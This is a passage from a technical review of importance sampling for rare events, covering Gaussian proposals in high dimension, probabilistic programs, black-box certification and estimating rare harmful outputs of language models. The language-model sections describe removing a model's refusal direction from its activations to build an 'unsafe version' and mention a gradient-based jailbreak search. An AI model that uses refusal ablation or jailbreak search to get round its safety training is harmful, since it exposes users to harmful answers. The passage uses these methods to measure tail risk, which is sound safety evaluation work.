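*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* keeps full covariance matrices but holds every variance above half its nominal value, so that the estimator's variance is finite. The estimator's variance can still be enormous in high dimension. A proposal with variance 0.55 in every irrelevant coordinate satisfies the constraint, but it multiplies M by 250 with ten such coordinates and by 10²⁴ with 100. The authors acknowledge this and give an example, a linear problem with 100 inputs and a failure probability of 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. They fitted a constrained mixture of 16 Gaussians by the adaptive cross-entropy method. Twenty estimates from this one proposal, with 100,000 draws each, ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴. The mixture has more than 80,000 parameters, and the variance floor does not reduce the number of samples needed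 to fit them.

Fitting by reverse divergence worked much better on the same problem, with a coefficient of variation of 0.6%. The reverse objective contains the formula for the nominal density, so it can keep irrelevant directions near their nominal distribution without having to learn that distribution from weighted failures. But moving the mean to the design point, at distance 3.5, would also give 0.6%.

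The authors also tested an image classifier with random disturbances to its weights, in 62 and 174 dimensions. Reverse fitting gave a coefficient of variation of about 0.7% in both cases, while forward fitting gave 14.5% in 174 dimensions. These tests are less demanding than the number of dimensions suggests, because the authors replaced the network's loss with a linear approximation, which makes failure depend on a single direction.

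The harder, 40-dimensional test uses the Powell function, a sum of ten terms that each involve four inputs. The paper's threshold of about 404 is far below the function's average of 3,060, so the event is rare only if failure means staying below the threshold. Failure then requires suitable values for all 40 inputs at once, much as in the example by Bai and colleagues. The reference probability is 3.15 × 10⁻⁵. The constrained mixture gave 3.40 × 10⁻⁵, while Safe-ICE, the cross-entropy variant with a heavy-tailed start, gave 9.14 × 10⁻²⁴. Several other fits in the paper gave 3.39 × 10⁻⁵, so the reference may be slightly low.

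These results come from one problem, and the Safe-ICE result comes from another programmer's code, so it may not reflect the method at its best. The constraint does not explain the success, because an unconstrained mixture fitted by forward divergence was the most accurate of all, with a coefficient of variation of 0.9% against 3.3% for its constrained counterpart. The failure region here is bounded, so even a narrow Gaussian gives a finite variance, and the constraint only makes the proposal wider than it should be. On the problems with 62 and 100 inputs, where the failure regions are unbounded, the same unconstrained method returned zero.

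### Simulators without a few important directions

The Powell test is encouraging because importance sampling succeeded even though the problem has no small set of important directions. It needed about 4,000 times fewer final draws than plain Monte Carlo. But the test has only 40 inputs, and its failures form a single cluster around the origin that a Gaussian fits well.

When failure requires every input to exceed a threshold, importance sampling can become much less effective as d rises. With equal thresholds, all but one of the eigenvalues of H are equal, so no truncation is justified. Even a Gaussian with exactly the right mean and covariance becomes a poor proposal. If p stays at 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, the Gaussian's divergence D is 2.5 for ten inputs, 7.8 for 100 and 12.4 for 1,000, compared with 15.1 for plain sampling. Using exp(D) as the measure of runs needed, the Gaussian reduces the number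 of runs relative to plain Monte Carlo by a factor of 270,000 at ten inputs but only 14 at 1,000, not counting any runs used for learning.

A harder version of this problem would make a good benchmark. It would give each input its own threshold and then apply a random rotation unknown to the sampler. The exact probability would still be a product of normal tail probabilities, but the sampler could no longer treat the inputs one at a time. If an importance sampling method stayed accurate on this benchmark with several hundred inputs, and used fewer runs than subset simulation even after counting all learning runs and gradients, that would be good evidence that importance sampling does not depend on low-dimensional structure. For real simulators, experimenters could publish the eigenvalues of H alongside the number of inputs, so that readers can tell a problem with 869 important directions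 from one with four.

Proving that importance sampling fails in high dimension would require a lower bound on the number of runs needed by any sampler that uses only scores, in a limit where p shrinks and d grows together. Showing that one family of proposals fails is not enough, because another might work. The theorem on covariance matrices does not cover that limit, and the analysis by Bai and colleagues covers it only for one kind of proposal.

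## Whether it extends to programs with random control flow

A Gaussian proposal in 1,000 dimensions is well defined, though it may be inefficient. When a program's loops and branches depend on its random choices, the number of dimensions changes from run to run, so no single Gaussian can cover all the runs. Importance sampling still works, but it is harder to find a good proposal for every path the program can take.

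### A density over runs of different lengths

Le, Baydin and Wood (2017), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, describe an execution trace as a list with one entry per random choice. Each entry has a value xₜ, an address aₜ and an instance number iₜ. The address identifies the command in the program text that drew the value, and the instance number counts how many values that command has drawn so far. A trace with T entries has density

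f(x) = ∏ f_{aₜ}(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where f_{aₜ} is the distribution that the command at address aₜ specifies, given the earlier choices.

The number of random draws, T, can differ between runs. A power-grid model that draws a repair time for each failed line draws none if every line holds and three if three lines fail. The draws can also differ in type, since a repair time is a positive number and a line failure is a yes or a no. A run with two repair times can't be averaged with a run that has none, so a fitted mean or covariance matrix has no meaning. The densities also have different units, per hour squared for two repair times and per hour cubed for three.

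One workaround gives every choice that could occur its own coordinate and ignores the unused ones. This requires a limit on how many times each loop can run. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Divide, Conquer, and Combine*, point out that an official example for the probabilistic programming language Pyro similarly caps the number of clusters in a model defined without a limit.

### Checking that a proposal is valid

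A trace proposal runs the program as usual but draws each value from a substitute distribution q. The weight of a run is

w = ∏ f_{aₜ}(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / q_{aₜ,iₜ}(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Every failing trace must have positive density under the proposal, and each factor must compare two distributions for the same instance of the same command. Matching choices by their position in the list is not enough, because the same position can hold different kinds of choices in different runs. If line 7 fails in one run and line 12 in another, the fifth entry may be a repair time in the first run and a yes-or-no choice in the second.

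These rules are easy to break when the proposal is a separate program, called a guide. *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) gives the example of a model that draws a positive number x and, if x is at least 2, also draws a number y between 0 and 1. A faulty guide draws x from a Poisson distribution, which produces only whole numbers, and omits y when x is above 10. *Trace types and denotational semantics for sound programmable inference in probabilistic languages* (Lew, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2020) warns that such programs can appear to run correctly while giving wrong results.

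*Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) has the user write each substitute distribution next to the command it replaces, so the guide always makes the same choices in the same order as the model. The user can still pick a distribution that gives zero probability to some values the model can produce.

Wang and colleagues keep the two programs separate and check that they follow the same protocol. In the example, the guide sends a positive number, and the model replies with the branch it took. The exchange then either ends or continues with a number between 0 and 1. For a recursive program, the protocol refers to itself, so a short description covers runs of any length. Software infers the protocol from the code. Wang and colleagues prove that if both programs follow it, the guide can produce exactly the traces that the model can produce given the observed data.

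The check took about ten milliseconds or less on the timed programs, and the resulting code ran 3% to 15% slower than handwritten code. The newer system covered 25 of 29 test models, compared with 18 for the earlier system by Lew and colleagues, which cannot handle general recursion. Unlike the newer system, the earlier one lets the guide make its choices in a different order from the model.

The check is stricter than necessary for rare failures, because a proposal may leave out runs that don't fail, and the best proposals do. The protocol can express only broad ranges such as "any positive number", so the check would reject a guide that draws x only from values above 2, even if failures occur only when x is above 2.

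### A loop with infinite variance

A proposal can pass the check and still have infinite variance. Suppose that a program continues a loop after each pass with probability 0.9. When the loop ends, the run fails with a small probability p, whatever its length. The proposal makes the final failure certain but continues the loop with probability only 0.8. A run that continues m times then has weight

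w = p × (0.1 × 0.9^m)/(0.2 × 0.8^m) = ½ p × 1.125^m

and the relative second moment is

M = Σ 0.2 × 0.8^m × ¼ × 1.125^(2m) = 0.05 Σ (0.81/0.8)^m

Each term is 1.25% larger than the one before, so the sum is infinite. For a nominal continuation probability a and a proposal probability b, the sum is finite only if b is greater than a², and then

M = (1 − a)² / [(1 − b)(1 − a²/b)]

With a = 0.9, this gives:

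| Continuation probability of the proposal | Average number of continuations | Relative variance of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | infinite |
| 0.82 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.85 | 5.7 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.5 |

Making the loop too long mostly wastes computing time, but making it too short can make the variance infinite. A fitted proposal can easily make it too short. If we estimate b from the share of continuations in ten equally weighted failing runs, the estimate falls below 0.81 about 3% of the time, and with five failing runs it does so 11% of the time.

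Naderiparizi, Ścibior and colleagues (2019), in *Amortized Rejection Sampling in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, prove a general condition for loops whose passes are independent and alike. If z stands for the choices in one pass, the variance is infinite when

E_q[(f(z)/q(z))² × P(continue | z)] ≥ 1

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.8 × 1.125² = 1.0125. If the passes depend on a state with finitely many values, the condition is that a matrix's largest eigenvalue must be below one, where each entry is the squared nominal transition probability divided by the proposal's probability for the same transition. For the fault counter, this condition gives the limit of 0.993 on the upward probability.

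An estimate with infinite variance still converges to the right answer, though more slowly, because the law of large numbers needs only a finite mean. Naderiparizi and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that infinite variance can make a sampler converge to a wrong answer without warning. In the example, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−0.47) instead of n^(−0.5), a difference nobody would notice. If the proposal continues with probability 0.5, the error shrinks only as n^(−0.15). Most samples of 1,000 runs then contain no run that continues more than ten times, although such runs make up 31% of the failure probability.

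A defensive mixture removes the problem if some runs use the nominal loop probability throughout, because the loop can then multiply a weight by only a limited factor, however long the run. If the mixing is done separately at each pass through the loop, there is no such limit, because the factors from the passes still multiply together.

Naderiparizi and colleagues propose a different remedy for loops that redraw a value until it meets a condition. Only the accepted value affects the rest of the run, so the weights of the rejected values just add noise. Their method drops these weights and multiplies the run's weight by the proposal's acceptance probability divided by the model's. It estimates the proposal's probability from fresh draws, and the inverse of the model's from the number of draws from the model until one is accepted. The resulting weight has finite variance if the weight computed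 with the exact ratio does. They found that PyProb, an existing tool, dropped the weights without applying the ratio, which biases the answer. The remedy does not help if every pass through the loop affects the result, for instance because each one adds wear to a machine.

### Letting a neural network propose each choice

Le and colleagues train a neural network to choose the substitute distributions. Its recurrent core stores information about the run so far, and each pair of address and instance number has its own small input and output layers. The software adds these layers when training first reaches a new pair. At each random choice, the network takes in the previous value and outputs the parameters of the next distribution.

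They call the method inference compilation, because the slow training happens once and the network can then handle any new data set quickly. The program supplies its own training examples. Each run produces a trace x and simulated data y, and training minimises

E[−ln q(x | y)]

Apart from a constant, this is the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution of traces given the data to the proposal, averaged over data sets. The examples come directly from the model, so they need no weights. Le and colleagues used the method to count and locate clusters of points and to read distorted text in Captcha images.

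That works because the network can learn something useful from almost any simulated data set. For a rare failure, the only data would be that the run failed. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, only one training run in ten million would fail, so the network would learn how ordinary runs behave. The staged thresholds of the cross-entropy method could supply the missing examples, because the two methods minimise the same divergence. The separate layers are also a weakness, because the network has no trained layers for the hundredth pass of a loop if no training run reached it.

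Language models avoid this second problem because the same network chooses every word, however long the text. Yang and colleagues add that a good proposal should raise the probability of every failing text by a similar factor, since a few texts whose probability is raised too little can have enormous weights. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of a proposal, and periodically move effort towards unfinished texts whose internal representations suggest that a failure is likely. This method is closer to splitting than to importance sampling and requires no training.

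### Splitting the program into paths

Zhou and colleagues divide the program instead. A path is the sequence of addresses in a run. All runs on one path make the same number and types of choices, so methods for fixed dimensions apply again. No run can follow two paths, so the failure probability is a sum:

p = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

where p_k is the probability that a run follows path k and fails. The algorithm works as follows:

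1. Run the program forwards a number of times and record the paths.
2. Choose a recorded path, favouring those that seem to contribute most or whose contribution is most uncertain.
3. Run several Markov chains restricted to that path and use importance sampling around them to estimate its contribution.
4. Propose a random change to the current trace. If it leads to a new path, record the path even if the Markov chain would have rejected the move.

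The last step matters because the first trace found on a good path is usually poor. An ordinary Markov chain rejects that trace and keeps no record of the path, while this algorithm first improves the trace with a few steps on that path.

Zhou and colleagues tested the algorithm on 150 data points from five clusters, using a model with no limit on the number of clusters. With a million samples, the algorithm visited between 23 and 27 paths and found that five clusters were almost certain, while five standard methods failed. They then raised the model's prior mean to about 90 clusters. By the Poisson formula, the prior probability of five clusters is then about 2 × 10⁻³³, although the paper gives about 10⁻¹⁴. The algorithm started near 90 clusters and moved down to five.

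The algorithm could find such an improbable path because it had data to guide it, and each step towards five clusters explained the points better. It would have no such guidance in searching for rare failures if the program reported only whether a run failed, because a path on which failures are possible looks like any other until a run on it fails. Luo, Filieri and Zhou (2020), in *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis*, accordingly call the approach unsuitable for rare events. Yuan Zhou is an author of both papers.

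Later work improves parts of this scheme. *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (2025) analyses the code in advance, so that after a change to one choice the sampler reruns only the affected parts, even in programs with an unbounded number of choices. *Rethinking Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) fits a separate proposal to each path. This is straightforward if discrete choices determine the path, since the proposal can fix them. If a branch depends on whether a continuous value exceeds 2, a normal proposal will sometimes draw a value that leads to another path. Importance sampling can give such draws zero weight, but they make the reverse divergence infinite, so the fitting has to allow for them.

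### Separating control flow from data

*Control-Data Separation and Logical Condition Propagation for Efficient Inference on Probabilistic Programs* (Hasuo, Oyabu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that finds paths from the program text instead of by running the program. An upper level picks a path from the program's flow graph, and a lower level samples the values along it. The average weight of these samples estimates how much the path contributes, and the upper level uses this estimate to decide how often to pick the path again.

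Before sampling, the method carries each condition backwards through the path. One example program loops, adding a random amount to a total on each pass until the total reaches 3, and accepts only runs that needed at least five passes. On the path with one pass, the condition requires a count of at least five but the count is one, so the method discards that path without drawing a sample.

Like the method of Zhou and colleagues, this one conditions a model on data, but it suits rare failures better. If we treat the failure as the condition at the end of the program, the method discards every path on which failure is impossible. It cannot discard a path on which failure has a probability of 10⁻¹², so the lower level would still have to find that failure by sampling. Hasuo and colleagues' proof that the upper level converges covers only programs with finitely many paths.

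### Solving for the failures before sampling

Luo and colleagues designed their method, SYMPAIS, to estimate the probabilities of rare events in software. It uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols in place of numbers and collects the conditions that lead down each path. In their example, the safety monitor of an aircraft calls a supervisor if the altitude is above 9,000, or if it is at most 9,000 and an obstacle is too close. This gives two path conditions:

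altitude > 9000

altitude ≤ 9000 and x² + y² ≤ 1

where x and y give the obstacle's position. For each path condition that leads to the event, SYMPAIS then does the following:

1. It splits the condition into parts that involve unrelated inputs, so that it can estimate each part separately and multiply the results.
2. A constraint solver finds inputs that satisfy the condition. These are failures, however improbable they may be.
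3. The method picks starting points from these solutions in proportion to their nominal density and starts 100 Markov chains inside the failure region.
4. At each step it places a Gaussian at the position of every chain, takes five draws from each, and weights them by the density of the whole mixture, as in population Monte Carlo.

The solver removes the need to find the first failure by chance, and the method needs no score for near misses.

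Luo and colleagues compare SYMPAIS with plain Monte Carlo and with qCoral, an older tool that divides the input space into boxes and samples only from boxes that contain both failures and non-failures. They gave each method a million samples and repeated each experiment 20 times. In the table, the ball has radius 1 and is centred where every input equals 1.

| Event | Inputs | Against plain Monte Carlo | Against qCoral |
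|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a ball | 8 | same error with under 5% of the samples | same error with under 10% |
| Inside a ring, independent inputs | 3 | about a tenth of the error | about a tenth of the error |
| Inside a ring, correlated inputs | 3 | nearly a tenth of the error | qCoral cannot run |
| Activation pattern of a neural network | 5 | smaller error | smaller error |

For the ball, qCoral was better with up to four inputs, but the number of boxes it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. On linear conditions with 5 to 25 inputs, which suit qCoral, the two tools were about equally accurate, except on one program where qCoral did better.

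These results are less relevant to rare failures in programs than they appear. With eight inputs, the ball has a probability of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, so a million plain samples would contain about 47 hits. The neural network is a small version of a collision-avoidance system for drones, but the event was that a particular set of neurons was active, not that a collision occurred. More importantly, every test starts from a known path condition, so the experiments measure how well SYMPAIS samples within a path but not how well it handles many paths.

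SYMPAIS can also miss part of a path's failure region. In a ring problem with two equally probable parts, chains that all started from one solution were still mostly in one part after 100 iterations. Starting the chains from varied solutions covered both parts, but Luo and colleagues describe this as a heuristic. SYMPAIS handles only continuous inputs. A programmer could replace a yes-or-no choice with a comparison between a uniform random number and a cut-off, but each outcome would then lead to a separate path.

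### When there are too many paths

Having infinitely many paths is not necessarily a problem. The loop example has one path for each length, and the 44 shortest account for 99% of the failure probability. But we would need to include the 175 shortest to prove that the omitted paths contribute less than 10⁻⁸, using only the probability that a run is long enough to reach them.

Random branches inside the loop make the number of paths much larger. If each pass also contains one random two-way branch, there are about 1.8 × 10¹³ paths with exactly 44 passes. A grid model with 100 lines has 161,700 ways for exactly three lines to fail, each with its own path if the program draws repair times only for failed lines. No method that examines paths one at a time can cover this many, and an estimate summed over only the paths found will be too low by an unknown amount.

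A proposal that shares parameters between paths can be defined without listing the paths. The simplest version has one multiplier per command, which stays the same from the first pass through a loop to the hundredth. A recurrent network can change the proposal from pass to pass, but training it requires many more failing runs.

Some newer tools calculate bounds or exact answers without sampling. Beutner, Ong and Zaiser compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds for recursive programs, and these bounds approach the true answer as the computation continues. Li, Han and He (2022), in *PROBTA*, test whether the probability of a violation stays below a given limit. Their method groups paths that share a proof of safety, so one proof can cover infinitely many paths.

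*Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2026) replaces continuous choices with discrete ones and passes the program to a model checker if the result is a finite Markov chain. This can work even with unbounded recursion, because paths that reach the same state merge. A loop with 10¹³ paths may have only a few hundred states, for example if only the number of times each branch was taken matters. If there are too many states to solve exactly, merging still helps importance sampling, because a proposal that depends on the current state doesn't need separate parameters for each path to that state.

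## Whether it works when the failure regions are unknown

A list of a program's paths or states does not show which of them lead to failure. An adaptive sampler must learn this from its own runs, which may never reach some of the failures. Engineers who test self-driving cars have tried to address this problem by reporting an upper bound. AI researchers have tried importance sampling on language models, whose failure regions nobody can write down.

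### Why a sampler cannot check its own coverage

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that an estimate can look accurate even when it misses a failure region. In the two-sided normal example, suppose that the proposal targets only the upper region, both thresholds grow in proportion, and the number of draws grows only as a power of the upper threshold. The estimate then omits the lower region, yet the relative variance computed from the sample almost certainly stays moderate. The missed region can even be the more probable one. With thresholds of 5 and −4, the estimate is about 110 times too low.

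A cleverer rule for choosing the draws cannot solve this in general. Suppose the simulator reports only whether each run failed, and we know nothing about the shape of the failure region. No proposal can give every set of outcomes more probability than the nominal distribution does. So for any small s, there is a set with nominal probability s that each draw from the proposal hits with probability at most s, and the system may fail on that set too. Adapting the proposal does not help, because until a draw lands in the set, a system that fails there produces the same output as one that does not. For s = 10⁻⁷, finding such a set with 95% probability takes at least 9.5 million draws, while plain Monte Carlo takes 30 million.

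This means that something other than the samples must show that no failures were missed, such as a proof about the model, which is how reduced models gave guaranteed intervals. It does not mean that missed failures are likely.

### Learning a region that contains every failure

Deep-PrAE, a method for black-box systems by Arief and colleagues, relies on an assumption about the shape of the failure region. A longer paper, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), defines black-box systems as those whose logic is unknown or too complicated to analyse, but whose input distribution is known and can be changed.

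The assumption is orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a run fails, so does every run whose inputs are all at least as large. Suppose a car brakes twice, with strengths 2 and 3, and the car behind crashes into it. Then strengths of 2 and 4 must also cause a crash. If instead strengths of 4 and 5 are safe, so is every combination with a first braking of at most 4 and a second of at most 5. Each safe run therefore rules out a rectangle of inputs, and the region outside these rectangles contains every failure.

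The method uses this as follows:

1. Collect some runs with any rare-event sampler, such as the cross-entropy method, and label each as a failure or not.
2. Train a neural network to separate the two groups. Adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the rectangles.
3. Find the most probable point in the region that the network classifies as failing. Discard everything on the far side of the flat surface through that point, and repeat until nothing is left. The points found are the dominating points of the learned region.
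4. Draw from an equal mixture of normals centred on these points, and estimate the probability of the learned region.

Step 3 is possible because the network is built from ReLU units, which output either zero or a linear function of their inputs. The boundary of the learned region is therefore made of flat pieces, so an integer program can find the closest point exactly. Step 4 needs no further runs of the simulator because it uses the network to identify failures.

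### The relaxed efficiency certificate

The learned region contains the true one, so its probability is an upper bound on p. Arief and colleagues therefore ask only that the estimate p̂ should not be much too low. An estimator has an upper-bound relaxed efficiency certificate if, for given ε and δ,

P(p̂ < (1 − ε)p) ≤ δ

with a number of draws that grows only as a power of ln(1/p). They prove that Deep-PrAE achieves this for monotone failure regions, normally distributed inputs and learned regions that meet some regularity conditions. The longer paper extends the theory to other light-tailed inputs.

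The certificate does not require the bound to be close to the true probability, so an estimator that always returns 1 would satisfy it without any draws. A separate theorem limits how much the learned region can exceed the true one, but one of its terms shrinks only as the number of first-stage runs to the power −1/d, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of inputs. With 15 inputs, halving that term takes about 33,000 times as many runs. The rectangles also become less useful as the number of inputs grows. If two runs each have 15 independent inputs from the same distribution, the chance that the first has the smaller value in all 15 is one in 32,768, so a typical safe run rules out very little.

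### Two tests of Deep-PrAE

The simpler test has two normally distributed inputs, two dominating points and a failure probability that falls to 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ at one setting. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was below 5% at most settings. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE took its first-stage runs from the same one-sided cross-entropy sampler and still produced upper and lower bounds that contained the true value.

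The other test simulates a human-driven car followed by an automated one. Every four seconds for a minute, a normally distributed random input changes how the lead car accelerates, which gives 15 inputs. The automated car uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance, and a collision counts as a failure. With 10,000 runs, plain Monte Carlo produced no collisions at any setting.

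At one setting, Deep-PrAE used 42 dominating points. Using the rectangles directly, without a network, gave 5,644 points, which took four times as long to find. Arief and colleagues say that Deep-PrAE could test whether the collision probability was below 10⁻⁸ with 1,000 runs in about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo. The simulation would measure the learned region with a relative error of about 1%, but this error doesn't include any difference between that region and the real one. The single-normal cross-entropy method and splitting both gave stable estimates lower than those from a mixture of 64 normals, which suggests that both missed some failures.

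Nobody knows the true collision probability, so this test can't confirm the bound. Arief and colleagues also describe the problem as only close to monotone, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

Their comparison with the rectangles is also puzzling. The network's region contains everything outside the rectangles, so with the same first-stage runs its probability must be at least as large as that of the region outside the rectangles. Yet they report that the network gave the tighter upper bound, by up to two orders of magnitude in the two-input test. Sampling error may be the reason, since the rectangle version's relative error reached more than 500%. If the software checked the containment only approximately, the network's bound would not be guaranteed.

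### Rare outputs of small language models

The words in a prompt have no natural order from mild to severe, so monotonicity doesn't help with language models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study transformers with one, two and four layers. Their inputs are 21 to 34 tokens (words or parts of words) long, with each token drawn independently from a known distribution, such as that of English text or Python code. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest score. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs a particular target token.

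The targets had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured with 4.3 billion random inputs per model and distribution. Each estimation method could make about 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

One importance sampling method tilts each position separately. If f_i is the nominal distribution of the token at position i, the proposal is

q_i(x) ∝ f_i(x) exp(s_i(x)/T)

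The score s_i(x) is an average gradient that estimates how much putting token x at position i raises the target's logit. T controls the strength of the tilt. The gradients depend on the rest of the input, so the method alternates between sampling inputs and updating the scores.

Such a proposal can't represent interactions between tokens. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely tokens and the model outputs the target only if the last two match. The failure region then has 1,000 separate parts, and a proposal that concentrates on one matching pair gives an estimate 1,000 times too low.

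The other importance sampling method therefore tilts the input as a whole:

q(x) ∝ f(x) exp(L(x)/T)

where L(x) is the target's logit for the entire input x. It draws from q with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk that replaces one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change so that, in the long run, it visits inputs in proportion to q. The gradient suggests the replacements, an idea taken from a program that searches for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training.

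Wu and Hilton also tried two methods that don't require finding a failing input. The simpler one fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other records the network's final activations, from which it computes the logits, for about 65,000 random inputs. It splits each set of activations into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder, then pairs every component with every remainder. The estimate is the share of the resulting 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations that would produce the target. After rescaling, the chosen direction points from the average activations to the nearest ones that would produce the target. That nearest point is the activation-space equivalent of the design point in structural reliability.

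The table gives the factor by which a typical estimate was wrong, calculated from the average squared errors of the logarithms.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Tilting each position | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Tilting the whole input | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

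The first row represents plain sampling, which cannot distinguish between these targets. All four methods beat plain sampling, though the normal curve did so only narrowly. Importance sampling did best at every model size. Tilting each position did worse as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

Importance sampling still depends on finding failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random, however, immediately gives the right probability.

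### What a zero estimate costs

The errors in the table are also lowered by information that a real user would lack. Many raw estimates were zero, which makes the logarithm infinite, so Wu and Hilton replaced every estimate p̂ with ap̂ᶜ + b and chose a, b and c to fit the known failure probabilities. They scored each target using a fit to the other targets, but someone estimating an unknown failure probability would not have those targets' probabilities either.

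Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the raw estimates on the same models and distributions. For the rarest targets, both importance sampling methods often found no input that produced the target and returned zero. To compare the methods anyway, Parulekar and Liu define a loss that stays finite:

loss(p, p̂) = p^(α−2) ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂

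This is smallest when p̂ equals the true probability p. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero, and α sets the cost of underestimating relative to overestimating. At α = 1.5 the two cost nearly the same. For p = 10⁻⁷ and the values of ε in their main comparison, the losses are:

| | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 334 |
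| α = 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 303,000 |

A few zeros therefore dominate a method's average. Their effect on the average depends heavily on ε, but Parulekar and Liu report that the ranking of the methods hardly changes when they vary ε over four orders of magnitude.

The ranking changes with α. At α = 1.5, multilevel splitting applied to the activations, which Parulekar and Liu propose, had the lowest loss on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombined activations beat splitting because recombined activations tend to overestimate. Someone checking a system against a safety limit may prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but its individual estimates can still be too low.

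The reference values are uncertain too. At p = 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four successes, so the reference has a standard error of nearly 50%. This is small compared with the methods' own errors.

Wu and Hilton's ranking therefore holds for estimates calibrated on known answers, while Parulekar and Liu's is the better guide when no answers are known. An estimate of zero is at least a visible sign of a problem, unlike an estimate that misses one of several failure regions.

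### Harmful answers to a fixed prompt

Chatbots usually choose their words at random, so even a single prompt has a failure probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five chat models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token, but to 74% of them at least once when 10,000 answers to each request were sampled at random.

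Their proposal is an unsafe version of the same model. They compare the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and take the difference as the direction that drives refusals. Removing part of each activation along this direction makes refusals less likely. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they mix in a share of the original model's probabilities at each token, and switch to the original model after a set number of tokens. They choose all the settings from a grid with the cross-entropy objective, using a tenth of the requests.

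The settings work well together. When the original model has a share of one half at every token, each token can multiply the weight by up to 2, which gives little protection over 200 tokens. Also sampling from the original model alone after the first ten tokens keeps every weight at or below 2^10, or 1,024.

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers are enough for probabilities near 10⁻⁴. The comparison is a weak check at that level because their plain sampling used 10,000 answers, which contain one failure on average when p = 10⁻⁴. They also left out requests for which plain sampling found no failure, where a missed region would matter most. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimate failure probabilities of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.1-8B and 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4,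 but no experiment tests these values. For Qwen2.5-7B the estimate was zero, yet it was 0.14 for a reworded version of the same request. The risk over many users may therefore depend mostly on a few wordings.

Liu and colleagues, who propose a splitting-like alternative, ran this method on a small story-writing model. A failure was a toxic story, which the model produced with probability 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each method used 14,336 stories per estimate, and they repeated each estimate 40 times. The last row comes from the binomial formula.

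| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Estimates of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe version as proposal | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 11% |
| Another learned proposal | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 13% |
| Liu and colleagues, lowest spread | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% |

Both learned proposals found failures far more often than plain sampling would, but their estimates varied more. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 answers per estimate, the unsafe-version method averaged 31% too low for one category of harm, 44% too low for another and 129% too high for a third. A single plain Monte Carlo estimate would typically be off by 19%, 16% and 62% for the same categories. These failures were common, with probabilities of 0.25% to 3.8%, which left little room for importance sampling to improve on plain sampling. Liu and colleagues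 were also running a competitor's method, perhaps not at its best settings, and a few large weights can distort a standard deviation. Still, the results conflict with those of Angell and colleagues, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Failures that the proposal was not built to find

Liu and colleagues also measured what happens when the definition of failure widens after the sampling is done. They counted a story as toxic if a classifier scored it at 5 or more, then reused the same stories with lower thresholds. The unsafe-version method was 3% off at the original threshold. When they lowered the threshold to 3, the true probability rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and the method's estimate was 58% too low, while the other learned proposal's was 61% too low. Most versions of their own method, which always samples from the original model, were within about 2%.

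This is the closest any of these language-model experiments comes to a test with unknown failure regions. It is an easy test, because milder toxic stories probably resemble the more toxic ones. A different kind of failure could be much further from anything the proposal produces.

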